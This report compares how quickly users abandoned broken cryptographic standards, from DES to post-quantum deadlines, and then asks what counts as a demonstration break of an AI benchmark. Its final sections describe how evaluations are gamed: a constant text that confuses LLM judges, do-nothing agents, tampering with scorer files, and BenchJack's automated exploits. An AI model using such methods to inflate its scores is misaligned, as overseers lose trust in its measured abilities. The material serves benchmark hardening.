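NIST first responded cautiously to EFF's machine. Its September 1998 bulletin, *Cryptography Standards and Infrastructures for the Twenty-First Century*, cited a New York Times report of the crack and said it appeared to show that "a single determined attacker" could build an effective machine. The bulletin contrasted this with the volunteer effort of 1997, but said only that organisations "may wish to consider" moving to Triple DES. NIST was still deciding what to do next, and one option was to recommend Triple DES only for data that was highly sensitive or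 had to stay secret for a long time.

The wording was much firmer on 15 January 1999, in NIST's *Announcing Draft Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3, Data Encryption Standard (DES)* (1999). Referring directly to the recent hardware attack, the agency wrote:

> "NIST can no longer support the use of the DES for many applications."

NIST cited the cost and search time of EFF's machine and expected the time to fall as technology improved. Most of the figures in the government's argument therefore came from the public demonstration, even though Wiener had published a faster and better-value design more than five years earlier.

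Taken literally, the 1997 and 1999 statements are compatible, since a cipher can be good enough for many applications and too weak for many others. NIST still thought in 1999 that an attack of this kind might pose little threat to information that needed only brief protection. But DES was no longer the default. In 1997 an agency could use DES unless it had a special need for something stronger, but by 1999 it needed a reason to use DES at all.

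The draft called for new systems to use Triple DES, with single DES "permitted for legacy systems only". Agencies with existing DES systems were to plan a move to Triple DES, starting with the critical ones. If they had to buy new equipment to support an old system, they were to choose Triple DES products where feasible and run them in single DES mode. Because Triple DES was compatible with single DES, they could later strengthen the system without replacing the equipment.

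The draft drew only four comments, all in favour of the revision. The final text of FIPS 46-3, NIST's *Data Encryption Standard (DES)* (1999), appeared on 25 October with essentially the same rules and took effect the following March. The rules had limited force because, as Smid points out, NIST had no authority to make anyone use its standards, and because agency heads could approve waivers.

The contrast between 1997 and 1999 suggests that the kind of demonstration mattered. Both searches recovered a real DES key in public, but Smid recalls some disagreement after the first about whether an attacker could realistically assemble so much computing power. EFF's machine settled that dispute. Timing may have mattered too, because NIST had no review due in 1997 and would have had to reopen the standard early.

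### Export controls

Landau links the crack to another change, the loosening of export controls on encryption. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had recommended loosening the controls immediately. Landau writes that nothing changed until EFF's machine broke DES, and that "at that point" the government relaxed the controls to allow DES in exported products.

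The White House announced a new encryption export policy on 16 September 1998, two months after the crack. Its *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998) attributes the policy to several months of talks with industry, law enforcement and privacy groups, and does not mention EFF. The policy let companies export DES without the earlier commitment to key recovery, and let some industries, including insurers and online merchants, obtain encryption with keys of any length. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Updates Export Controls on Encryption Products* announced the regulations that put the policy into force.

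The timing has other good explanations. The existing arrangement for DES exports was due to expire on 31 December 1998, so officials had to make a decision that autumn. American companies had also complained for years that the controls cost them sales to foreign competitors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. The crack may have helped by making DES look like a smaller loss to the intelligence agencies, but Landau's evidence is mainly the order of events.

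Easing DES exports did nothing to retire the cipher. It made DES simpler to sell abroad just after EFF had shown how cheaply an attacker could break it. The parts of the policy that allowed longer keys were more useful to anyone trying to replace DES.

### Nine years to the end of federal use

NIST proposed new rules six months after the crack, but federal agencies could keep using some DES products for almost nine years.

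| Date | Step | Time since the crack |
|---|---|---|
| September 1998 | NIST suggests considering Triple DES | 2 months |
| 16 September 1998 | White House announces looser export rules | 2 months |
| 15 January 1999 | NIST withdraws its general support for DES and publishes the draft of FIPS 46-3 | 6 months |
| 25 October 1999 | NIST publishes the final FIPS 46-3 | 15 months |
| 25 March 2000 | FIPS 46-3 takes effect | 20 months |
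| 2 October 2000 | NIST chooses Rijndael as the AES | 2 years 3 months |
| 6 December 2001 | NIST announces approval of the AES standard | 3 years 5 months |
| 19 May 2005 | NIST announces the withdrawal of DES | 6 years 10 months |
| 19 May 2007 | Transition period for federal agencies ends | 8 years 10 months |

The 2005 withdrawal came in stages. Under NIST's *DES Transition Plan* (2005), laboratories had already stopped accepting new DES products for testing in February of that year. Agencies could keep using approved products for two more years, but NIST strongly advised against it and told them they had to accept the risk. After May 2007, DES was acceptable only as a component of Triple DES. The official reason for the withdrawal was that DES no longer gave federal information the security it needed, which had arguably been true since at least 1998. By 2005, however, agencies had been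 able to use AES for more than three years.

There is less evidence on what ordinary users did. *NIST goes public to keep federal secrets* (Jackson, 2001) reported in June 2001 that government agencies were already phasing out DES except in legacy systems. DES lasted longer in finance. NIST's history, written about two years after the crack, says American financial services relied almost entirely on DES to encrypt transactions. John Gilmore's prediction that DES-only products would no longer sell was therefore too optimistic, at least for banks, although some of their equipment may have been running Triple DES.

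In December 2006, Scott Kelly wrote a warning about DES for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. Kelly (2006), in *Security Implications of Using the Data Encryption Standard (DES)*, complained that people were still building DES into new applications, even though a machine like EFF's would by then have cost about $15,000 or less. Kelly wondered why people were ignoring the warnings and guessed that developers might not understand how weak DES had become. Existing systems still used DES because replacing them all at once would have been very expensive.

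DES stayed in some software much longer. Khare (2025), in *Removal of DES in Kerberos for Windows Server and Client*, announced that Microsoft would remove DES from Kerberos, a network login system, in its newest versions of Windows from September 2025, 27 years after the crack. Hardly anyone was relying on it by then, since Microsoft had switched it off by default from Windows 7 onward and kept it only for compatibility with other companies' software.

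### The review due in December 1998

The best evidence that the crack changed policy is NIST's own explanation. *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3, Data Encryption Standard* (1999) refers to reports since 1998 that attackers could find DES keys by exhaustive search, and says that "because of this" NIST proposed the new standard. But NIST also had to review DES in December 1998. It published its proposal a few weeks after that date and the final standard ten months after it. So the crack doesn't seem to have made NIST act ahead of schedule, and any effect must have been on what the review decided.

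Some of that decision was predictable before the crack. In September 1997 NIST had warned that it might not choose the AES before the 1998 review ended and that "an interim solution(s) may be necessary". Triple DES was the obvious candidate, since NIST was already recommending it to agencies with greater needs and helping the banks to standardise it. NIST would quite likely have added it to the standard in early 1999 even if EFF had never built the cracker.

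NIST's treatment of digital signatures, which are codes that prove who sent a message, gives a rough comparison. In 1998 the federal standard allowed only one method of making them. NIST wanted to add the popular RSA method but waited for the banking committee to finish its own standard, then approved the addition in December 1998, according to a NIST bulletin of February 1999. NIST adopted this banking standard within weeks of the DES proposal, without any public break to prompt it.

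However, NIST left the existing signature method fully approved alongside RSA, while it confined single DES to legacy systems. The comparison is imperfect because nobody thought the signature method was as weak as DES. Still, it suggests that adding Triple DES was fairly routine and that the restriction on single DES needs another explanation. The crack is a good one, particularly as NIST was still considering a narrower recommendation in September 1998.

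Even without EFF's machine, NIST would have had other evidence by the time it finished the review. The volunteers' PCs alone were testing roughly 150 billion keys a second in January 1999, enough to find a DES key in under three days on average. That might have persuaded officials, but they had already explained away one volunteer search and could have done so again.

The demonstration ended NIST's general endorsement of DES and probably moved new systems to Triple DES sooner than the review alone would have. It did not start AES. How much time it saved depends on what NIST would otherwise have decided. If NIST had allowed single DES in new systems until AES was ready, the demonstration brought the restriction forward by about 20 months, from December 2001 to March 2000. A normal five-year reaffirmation would have run to the end of 2003, for a gain of nearly four years. NIST might also have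 imposed the same restriction anyway, in which case the demonstration saved no time. The 20-month figure seems the most plausible, because NIST was already studying fifteen candidate ciphers and had little reason to reaffirm DES for another five years.

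## What happened when other cryptographic standards were broken

The DES case alone can't show whether public demonstrations speed up migration, because NIST was due to review the cipher anyway. Three later cases add a little evidence: researchers publicly broke the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 and the wireless encryption method WEP, and users abandoned them at very different speeds. The current move to quantum-resistant cryptography is a useful comparison because governments have set deadlines for it without a demonstrated break.

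### MD5 and the forged certificate authority

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length fingerprint, and a digital signature covers only the fingerprint. A collision is two different files with the same fingerprint, so a signature on one is also valid on the other.

Collisions always exist, since there are more possible files than fingerprints, but with a good hash function, finding one takes too much computation to be practical. Brute force takes about 2^(k/2) attempts for a k-bit fingerprint. MD5, which dates from 1991, has 128-bit fingerprints, so finding a collision should take about 2^64 attempts. *MD5 considered harmful today* (Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues, 2008) reports that cryptographers noticed weaknesses in MD5's design in 1993 and that Xiaoyun Wang and Hongbo Yu presented a collision in 2004. By 2008 a PC could produce one in seconds.

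The 2004 demonstration had little effect on the companies that used MD5. Wang and Yu's method produced two blocks of meaningless data with the same MD5 hash, and it wasn't obvious how a criminal could use them. Over the next three years, researchers described ways to abuse such collisions in digital signatures, but only in theory.

Sotirov and colleagues used one of these attacks against the system that protects websites. A secure website has a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to its public key. A company called a certificate authority signs the file, and browsers trust any certificate validly signed by an authority on their list. The team prepared two certificates with the same MD5 fingerprint, one for an ordinary website and one that made its holder a certificate authority. They paid a commercial authority to sign the ordinary one, then copied the signature onto the other.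 As a result, every common browser accepted them as an authority, and they could have impersonated any bank or shop on the web.

The team presented the result in Berlin on 30 December 2008 and withheld the key details of their method until March 2009 to give issuers time to react. Finney (2008), in a mailing-list summary of the work, listed six issuers that still used MD5. The team had collected 30,000 certificates. About 9,000 of them had MD5 signatures, and 97% of those came from one brand, RapidSSL. The team ran the computation on 200 PlayStation 3 consoles.

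VeriSign, which owned RapidSSL, stopped signing the brand's certificates with MD5 within hours of the talk, probably the fastest response to any cryptographic break discussed here. VeriSign said it had already planned to drop MD5 by the end of January 2009. If it would have met that date, the demonstration sped up the change by about a month at the issuer responsible for nearly all the vulnerable certificates. But the plan could have slipped, since the company had already had four years to act.

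The fix was unusually easy. The attack works only if an issuer signs a certificate that the attacker has prepared, so issuers stopped further forgeries by no longer signing with MD5, and they didn't have to replace existing certificates. They could switch to SHA-1, which was already widely used. An issuer that couldn't switch immediately could put random serial numbers in its certificates so that an attacker couldn't predict the exact file it would sign. Sotirov and colleagues called such repairs "mere band-aids".

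MD5 remained in use outside the web. In May 2012 security researchers discovered Flame, espionage malware that had mainly infected computers in the Middle East. Its makers had used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft signature, which made Flame look like a Windows update. A Microsoft licensing service was still signing certificates with MD5 more than a year after the Berlin talk. Microsoft revoked the certificates involved within days of the discovery, and in early 2014 it released an update that made Windows reject most remaining MD5 certificates.

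Marc Stevens, one of the Berlin team, analysed Flame and found that its makers had used an unpublished collision method, so they had evidently done their own cryptanalysis. The public demonstration had given Microsoft a good reason to stop using MD5, but the attackers didn't need it to learn that such an attack was possible.

### SHA-1 left the web before anyone had a collision

SHA-1, which NIST proposed in 1995, has 160-bit fingerprints, so finding a collision by brute force takes about 2^80 attempts. In 2005 Wang, Yu and Yiqun Lisa Yin described a method that should need only 2^69, about 2,000 times fewer. That was still too many for a public demonstration. NIST had already published a successor, the SHA-2 family, in 2001.

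NIST began retiring SHA-1 on the basis of a theoretical attack alone, years before the first public collision in 2017. By 2008 it was advising users to replace the function by 2010. It deprecated SHA-1 in 2011, discouraging further use without forbidding it, according to Dark Reading's *NIST Finally Retires SHA-1, Kind Of* (2022). Vumetric's *NIST says you better dump weak SHA-1 ... by 2030* (2022) reports that NIST disallowed SHA-1 for most digital signatures in 2013 because of the theoretical attack.

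The browser makers had more direct power over websites. In 2013 Microsoft announced that Windows would reject SHA-1 website certificates from the start of 2017, and in late 2014 Google's Chrome browser began showing warnings on some sites that used them. Website owners had to replace their certificates or lose visitors, whether or not they thought SHA-1 was unsafe.

Industry rules banned new SHA-1 certificates from the start of 2016, but in 2015 a group of certificate issuers proposed allowing them for another year. That October, Stevens, Pierre Karpman and Thomas Peyrin published a collision in the inner part of SHA-1 and estimated that a full one would cost $75,000 to $120,000 in rented computing. The issuers withdrew their proposal. The partial break and its cost estimate therefore probably saved up to a year, though the migration was already under way. A few payment companies still got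 exceptions in 2016 because their card terminals couldn't handle SHA-2. According to SecurityWeek, issuers had stopped altogether by 1 January 2017.

In February 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. Finding them took about 2^63 attempts, and brute force would have taken more than 100,000 times as many. Most of the web had already moved off SHA-1 by then.

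Other users were much slower. Vumetric's *Goodbye SHA-1* (2022) reports that 2,272 software libraries federally accredited since January 2018 still supported SHA-1 in 2022. In December of that year, NIST (2022) set a deadline of 31 December 2030, after which products that include SHA-1 as an approved algorithm will lose their active validation and federal agencies will no longer be able to buy them. The deadline is almost 14 years after the collision and 25 years after the theoretical attack. The long delay is less risky because some uses of SHA-1 don't depend on collisions being hard to find, and NIST had told agencies again in 2015 to stop using it for those that do.

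### WEP and the networks nobody could switch off

Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP) was the original encryption method for Wi-Fi networks. It encrypts each packet using a secret key combined with a short number, which changes from packet to packet and is sent unencrypted. In August 2001, Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir showed in *Weaknesses in the Key Scheduling Algorithm of RC4* that certain values of this number reveal something about the secret key. An eavesdropper who records enough packets can work out the whole key, and a longer key hardly helps.

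Within weeks of the publication of an attack on WEP, the original Wi-Fi encryption standard, Adam Stubblefield, John Ioannidis and Aviel Rubin used it to recover the key of a working network. They had the administrator's permission and used an ordinary wireless card. Free software that automated the attack appeared the same month. This was closer to the situation of real victims than anything researchers did to DES or MD5, since the attacker only had to listen from within radio range.

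But no replacement was ready. The Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry group that certifies wireless products, introduced a repair called WPA in 2003. WPA kept WEP's cipher but changed how it handled keys, so many owners could install it on existing equipment as a software update. WPA2, a proper successor based on AES, followed in 2004, and the Alliance required it in newly certified products from 2006.

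Many owners kept using WEP anyway. Starting in 2005, intruders stole details of at least 45 million payment cards from the American retailer TJX, apparently after getting in through store networks that used WEP. TJX was converting to WPA at the time. In 2007 Erik Tews, Ralf-Philipp Weinmann and Andrei Pyshkin shortened the attack to less than a minute. From April 2009, the payment card companies banned WEP in new systems that handle card data. They banned it in existing systems after June 2010, nearly nine years after the first demonstration. By coincidence, federal agencies took about as long to stop using DES after EFF's crack.

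The card companies could threaten shops with penalties, but nobody had similar power over households. An old router using WEP kept working, and its owner saw no warning.

### Deadlines without a demonstration

Public-key cryptography lets computers that have never shared a secret agree on a key and check each other's signatures. RSA, the best-known method, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and its main rivals depend on related problems. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve these problems quickly. Nobody has built such a machine, as EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) notes, and no quantum computer has publicly broken a deployed key.

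The US government has nevertheless set dates for the replacement. As of early December 2026, the main ones are:

- **1 January 2027:** new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.
- **31 December 2030:** civilian agencies must use quantum-resistant methods to agree on keys in their high-value and high-impact systems, under Executive Order 14412, which President Trump signed in June 2026 and which appears in the Federal Register (2026).
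- **31 December 2031:** the same systems must use quantum-resistant signatures.
- **After 2035:** NIST will disallow the vulnerable algorithms in its standards altogether, having deprecated them after 2030.

According to *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026), Canada, Australia, Japan and the UK have set milestones between 2028 and 2030 for moving critical government systems to post-quantum cryptography. Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare aim to finish their own transitions in 2029.

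The main reason for moving this early is that an adversary can record encrypted traffic now and read it once a suitable machine exists. The executive order gives this reason, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting such traffic. If a diplomat sends a message in 2034 that must stay secret for 20 years, and an adversary who recorded it builds the machine in 2045, the message is exposed nine years too soon, even if the ministry adopts new encryption in 2035. The quantum researcher Michele Mosca's rule is that if the years data must stay secret plus the years migration will take exceed the years until the machine arrives, it is already too late to protect some of the data. NIST estimates that adoption could take 10 to 20 years, so under this rule, data that must stay secret for 20 years is safe only if the machine is at least 30 years away.

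With signatures, by contrast, a forger has to act while people still rely on the old method, which is presumably why the order allows an extra year for them. For the same reason, waiting for a demonstration does more harm with encryption than with hash functions. Once browsers dropped SHA-1, later forgeries no longer worked against them, but changing an encryption standard can't protect messages that an adversary has already copied.

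The replacement is mostly ready. NIST published three quantum-resistant standards in August 2024, one for agreeing on keys and two for signatures. The key standard, ML-KEM, and the main signature standard, ML-DSA, both rely on lattice problems, which involve finding particular points in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) points out that the planned non-lattice backup for ML-KEM is unfinished.

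That gap became more important on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published four theoretical papers on a quantum attack against some of the mathematics behind the lattice standards. Anthropic and a panel of 21 outside cryptographers agreed that the attack is impractical at real key sizes. Three days later, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in the standards and urged organisations to move to them faster.

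US security agencies also called for a faster migration that week because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but the agencies didn't say which. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's work, and that the NSA's guidance left the lattice standards in place. So far, officials have treated theoretical attacks as a reason to retire the old algorithms but only to monitor the new ones. This is reasonable, since Shor's method would break today's keys on a large enough quantum computer, while the lattice attack would remain impractical even with one.

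It's too early to call this a fast migration. According to EconoTimes, the Government Accountability Office reported in October 2026 that none of 24 large federal agencies had fully carried out the three preparatory practices it examined. The deadlines show that governments will order a migration without a demonstration, but agencies still have to carry it out.

### What predicts a fast migration

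| Standard | First theoretical result | First public demonstration | Successor ready by then? | Who could compel a change? | How long use continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1977 cost estimate | 1997 by volunteers, 1998 by EFF | Triple DES nearly, AES in 2001 | NIST, weakly | Federal agencies until 2007 |
| MD5 | 1993 | 2004 collision, 2008 forged authority | Yes | Browser makers and a few issuers | Largest web issuer stopped within hours of the 2008 result, Windows accepted some MD5 certificates until 2014 |
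| SHA-1 | 2005 | 2017 | Yes, since 2001 | Browser makers for the web, NIST for federal purchases | New web certificates ended before the collision, federal products may keep it until the end of 2030 |
| WEP | 2001 | 2001, within weeks | No, repair in 2003 and successor in 2004 | Card companies for shops, nobody for homes | Card payment systems until 2010, homes for longer |
| RSA and related methods | 1994 | None | Mostly, since 2024 | Governments for their own systems, browser makers for the web | High-value US systems until 2030 or 2031, others until 2035 |

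A demonstration seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a fast migration. Website owners stopped using SHA-1 before anyone had found a collision, while many WEP users kept using it for years after free software could break into their networks.

The best evidence that demonstrations matter comes from comparing the two MD5 results. In both 2004 and 2008, issuers had an alternative to MD5 and browser makers could have forced them to use it. The difference was that the 2008 team attacked the issuers' own product. Similarly, NIST reacted more firmly to EFF's DES-cracking machine than to the less realistic volunteer searches. Both cases suggest that a demonstration has more effect when it closely resembles an attack on the people who have to act. But VeriSign had already planned to drop MD5 a month after the 2008 demonstration, so this conclusion should not be given too much weight.

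Having a successor ready helps to retire a broken standard, but it isn't enough. SHA-2 was available for about 15 years before the web finished moving to it, and people kept using WEP long after WPA2 came out. When no standard replacement exists, even careful users have to wait for one, as WEP users did in 2001.

Of the three factors, the presence of a party able to compel the change looks like the best predictor. SHA-1 provides the cleanest comparison, because web certificates and federal software faced the same attack and had the same successor. The web moved about 14 years before the federal deadline, and browser makers could refuse old certificates. The comparison is imperfect because some federal uses of SHA-1 were safe from collisions. It also matters whether that party wants to act. Browser makers could have forced out MD5 after 2004 but didn't, so one effect of a demonstration may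 be to persuade the few organisations that can make everyone else move to do so.

This analysis rests on five cases, one of them unfinished. Three yes-or-no factors can combine in eight ways, so there are more combinations than cases, even before considering the cost of switching or the number of users. The choice of end date also changes the result. The SHA-1 migration was fast if it ended with web certificates in 2017, but very slow if it ends in 2030. The table also covers only famous breaks, so it omits standards that users quietly dropped.

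The cases also influenced each other. Sotirov and colleagues used their attack on MD5 to warn that SHA-1 would probably be broken too, and the browser makers who later rejected SHA-1 had seen both that attack and Flame. The table lists SHA-1 as a standard that the web abandoned without a demonstration, but the demonstration against MD5 may have been part of the reason.

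## What counts as a demonstration break of an AI evaluation

Cryptographic breaks seem to have more effect when they closely resemble a real attack. Some published attacks on AI benchmarks come close to what a dishonest developer could do in an official test, while others are bug reports or attacks on a modified copy of the benchmark.

### Four conditions

To be comparable with the 1998 DES cracker, a break should meet four conditions:

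- It defeats the real evaluation under its normal rules. This means the official tasks and scorer, and a tested system with only the information and tools that any other system would have.
- Other people can check it. They need the attacker's code, or at least the complete outputs so that they can score them again.
- The attacker states what it cost.
- The system gets its score without the ability that the evaluation measures.

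The last condition was unnecessary for DES, because finding the key by any method defeats the cipher. A high score defeats a benchmark only if the system didn't earn it, and judging whether it did requires a view of what the benchmark's makers wanted to measure.

The normal rules are also harder to pin down for a benchmark than for a cipher. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where Hamin and Edelman did their review, found that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not make clear which was preferred, so CAISI learned of the difference from other evaluators' published transcripts (records of everything an agent did during a run). An agent could therefore look up a fix online in one laboratory but not in another, and both would report the result as a SWE-bench Verified score.

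Written rules can have gaps too. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web software. CAISI's instructions for its version didn't require models to use the specified flaw, and some models got credit for crashing the server by generic means. CAISI has since added the rule and says evaluators also need to enforce such rules, so that models can't gain by ignoring them. For a demonstration break, "normal rules" should mean the official procedure, including the checks that organisers actually carry out, because a prohibition that nobody enforces does little to protect a benchmark.

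The cost of a break also means something different for an AI evaluation than it did for DES. EFF's machine needed a new search for each key, so DES users could judge from its price which opponents could afford to read their messages. An exploit against a scorer may take skill to find, but anyone can then reuse it for almost nothing. Cheating saves the expense of building a better model, but it saves little on running the test. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine benchmarks, or less than $2 a run. The cost of finding an exploit is still worth stating, because if it was cheap to find, somebody else is more likely to have already found it in private.

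### A constant answer that matched the leaders

Some benchmarks use an AI model as the judge. In AlpacaEval 2.0, for example, the judge compares the tested model's reply to each of 805 requests with a reference model's reply. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested three such benchmarks with a "null model", a program that ignores the request and always returns the same text.

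The null model won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, after the benchmark's usual correction for length. The best verified real model at the time had won 57.5%, and the best unverified entry 78.5%. On MT-Bench, where a judge gives marks out of ten, the null model scored 9.55, against a previous best of 8.96. On Arena-Hard-Auto, its 83.0% essentially tied the leader's 82.6%, since the margin of error was more than a point either way.

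The wording of the constant text mattered. Replies that simply praised themselves won less than 1% of the time. The version that worked confused the judge about which parts of its input were instructions and which were answers. A handwritten version won 76.8% of the time on AlpacaEval, and an automated search for better wording raised that to the final score.

This attack meets most of the conditions well. Zheng and colleagues used the benchmarks' official templates and assumed that the attacker couldn't see the test questions, so they tuned their fixed text on a different, public set. They released their code. They reported that the experiments took a few hours on eight graphics processors, which is a useful but incomplete indication of cost because they also had to query a commercial model as the judge. Their program returns the same text whatever the question, so it plainly has no conversational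 ability.

It is doubtful whether the null model attack meets the condition about normal rules. Anyone who read a few of the model's replies would have noticed that something was wrong, so the attack defeats a leaderboard only if nobody reads them. Zheng and colleagues called their experiments mainly a proof of concept and warned that a real cheat could use an AI model to write subtler replies. That is plausible, but the replies in their demonstration were crude.

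### An agent that does nothing

The simplest break of an agent benchmark required no attack. The airline part of τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The scorer checks whether the airline's database ends in the right state. For these requests, that is the state it started in, so an agent that does nothing also passes.

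An agent that returns an empty reply also leaves the database unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly capable model at the time, passed 35%. Only 6% of the retail tasks have this problem.

In *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, a talk about the same work, Kang compares the do-nothing agent with a different OpenAI model, but the model named in the talk's transcript differs from the one in its summary. The paper's comparison with GPT-4o is safer to quote. The do-nothing agent's 38% doesn't depend on which model it is compared with, and anybody can check it by running an empty program.

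Zhu and colleagues use this case to distinguish two ways a score can go wrong. A benchmark has task validity if the systems that can complete its task are exactly those with the intended ability. It has outcome validity if the scorer passes exactly those attempts that complete the task. They classify τ-bench's flaw as a failure of task validity, because an agent can succeed without looking anything up or understanding the ticket rules. SWE-bench Verified falls short on outcome validity, because its tests sometimes pass a patch that doesn't fix the bug.

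The do-nothing agent meets the conditions, but it is only a partial break because it cannot score above 38%. If another agent scores 80%, at least 42 points must come from tasks where it had to do something. High scores on the airline tasks were therefore still informative, although low scores were close to meaningless. Zhu and colleagues found a second flaw that raised the possible overestimate to 40%, but this hardly changes the conclusion.

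They examined ten agent benchmarks and found problems of task validity in seven and of outcome validity in seven. Not all of these problems are breaks. An agent could completely defeat SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, by altering files that the scorer relied on, which let it score 100% without completing any job. KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics processors, overstated correctness by about 31 points because its checks covered too few kinds of input. But the programs it wrongly passed weren't empty and showed at least some of the ability. One part of OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop computers, understated a leading agent's performance by 28 points because websites had changed since its makers wrote the tasks. This is a serious measurement error, but it isn't a demonstration break because it didn't raise anyone's score.

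### BenchJack

The closest parallel to EFF's machine is BenchJack, a tool that Wang and colleagues built in 2026 to attack benchmarks automatically. It directs an AI coding agent through a three-stage audit. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and where a tested system's output reaches the scorer, then searches the code for known types of flaws. Finally, it writes an attack and keeps revising it to pass as many tasks as possible.

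The auditor can read the benchmark's source code, but during the run the attack may rely only on what a tested model could observe and do. The attack must start the benchmark in the official way, use the benchmark's own agent program or a minimal one, and leave the benchmark's files alone before the run. Where a benchmark had a working agent program, a script with prepared replies replaced the model, so skill at the tasks could not have contributed to the score.

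Letting the auditor read the source code is reasonable because the benchmarks' code is public, and a developer who wanted a better score could read it too. Cryptographers likewise judge a cipher on the assumption that attackers know its design. But a model meeting the benchmark for the first time might not find the same exploit, so BenchJack's demonstration does not establish what models usually do.

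Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes. In general terms, these are:

- poor separation between the agent and the scorer
- answers that the agent can reach
- a scorer that runs code supplied by the agent
- an AI judge that the answers themselves can instruct
- text matching that is too loose
- gaps in the scoring logic
- trust in results that the agent could have altered
- permissions that the agent doesn't need

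BenchJack reported 219 flaws across ten benchmarks but confirmed far fewer by experiment. The auditing agent listed the flaws mainly by reading code, and some may be impossible to exploit on their own. Most are therefore theoretical attacks, similar to the DES cost estimates. The ten working attacks, one for each benchmark, are the candidates for demonstration breaks.

| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Tasks passed by the first attack | Tasks passed by a new attack after one round of patches |
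|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs | 500 | 100% | 80% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Longer software tasks | 731 | 100% | 23% |
| FrontierSWE | Very long software tasks | 17 | 100% | 100% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 89 | 100% | At least half |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 88 | 90% | 90% |
| MLE-bench | Machine learning engineering | 75 | 99% | 99% |
| OSWorld | Desktop computing | 369 | 100% | 8% |
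| WebArena | Using websites | 812 | 100% | Less than half |
| NetArena | Managing networks | 5,030 | 99% | 69% |
| AgentBench | Mixed | 903 | 33% | 15% |

The attacks got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a task. AgentBench was the exception because it combines several kinds of task, and the attack worked on only one. The task counts aren't all consistent. For Terminal-Bench, the paper lists 89 tasks, but its detailed account reports success on 241 out of 241.

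Poor separation and misplaced trust were the most common causes of these complete defeats. Both usually affect every task at once, so the attacker doesn't have to study individual tasks. Other classes accounted for more of the 219 listed flaws but did less damage, since many affected a single task.

The results also show that how gameable an evaluation appears can depend heavily on who examines it. Zhu and colleagues had examined WebArena a year earlier and estimated that its flaws inflated scores by between 1.4% and 5.2%. BenchJack passed all 812 tasks. The two figures are compatible because the earlier one came from particular scoring errors and the later one from an attempt to get the highest possible score.

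### Testing BenchJack against the conditions

Readers can check BenchJack's results because Wang and colleagues released the tool. It falls short on cost because the results give the share of tasks passed but no price, so readers can't compare the effort with EFF's $210,000. Anyone who runs the tool could work out the cost fairly easily.

The study is convincing because it limited what the attacks could do, but some attacks stretched those limits. On WebArena, an AI judge grades some of the tasks, and the script standing in for the tested model also answered the requests meant for the judge, which a real model taking the test couldn't do. This may not have changed the result much, because the attack could reach the reference answers and the real judge would probably have accepted many of them. Still, the count of 812 doesn't purely reflect what a tested model could have achieved.

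The MLE-bench attack seems to have broken BenchJack's rules. BenchJack instructed its auditor not to download files to cheat, but the attack downloaded public data and used it to reconstruct hidden answers. The attack still meets the condition because the benchmark gave agents open network access, so a model being tested could have done the same.

The repaired version of FrontierSWE is the weakest case. BenchJack again passed all 17 tasks, but the experiment used minimal substitutes because the official software images were unavailable. On several tasks, missing files stopped the scoring script before the new defences had loaded. Wang and colleagues argue that the attack would also succeed where the defences did load. That prediction is reasonable, but the experiment didn't demonstrate a break of the real, repaired evaluation.

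| Case | Real evaluation, normal rules | Others can check | Cost stated | No relevant ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null model | Yes, unless a person reads the replies | Yes | Computing time only | Yes |
| Do-nothing agent | Yes | Yes | No, but close to nothing | Yes, for scores up to 38% |
| BenchJack's first attacks | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes |
| BenchJack's attack on the repaired FrontierSWE | No | Partly | No | Yes |

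None of these meets every condition as fully as EFF's machine did. The best cases don't report what their attacks cost, but that is a minor defect, not a reason to dismiss them, because the attacks are evidently cheap to repeat.

### Patches that held and patches that didn't

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the benchmarks they broke could be repaired or needed a new design. They gave an AI coding agent each attack and the list of flaws, and the agent patched the benchmark. The patches nearly always worked against the original attack, which then passed almost no tasks.

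BenchJack then audited the patched versions for new attacks. On six of the ten benchmarks, the new attack passed more than half as many tasks as the first one had. Someone who reran only the original exploit would have concluded that all ten repairs had worked. A maintainer who fixes a published exploit and then declares the benchmark safe makes the same mistake.

The four benchmarks that improved most were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Their designs already had some protections, such as stronger separation between agent and scorer. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, BenchJack could pass fewer than 10% of tasks on all four, and none on WebArena and OSWorld. It could pass only 33% of AgentBench tasks at the start, so the paper's summary of "near 100% to under 10%" overstates that benchmark's improvement.

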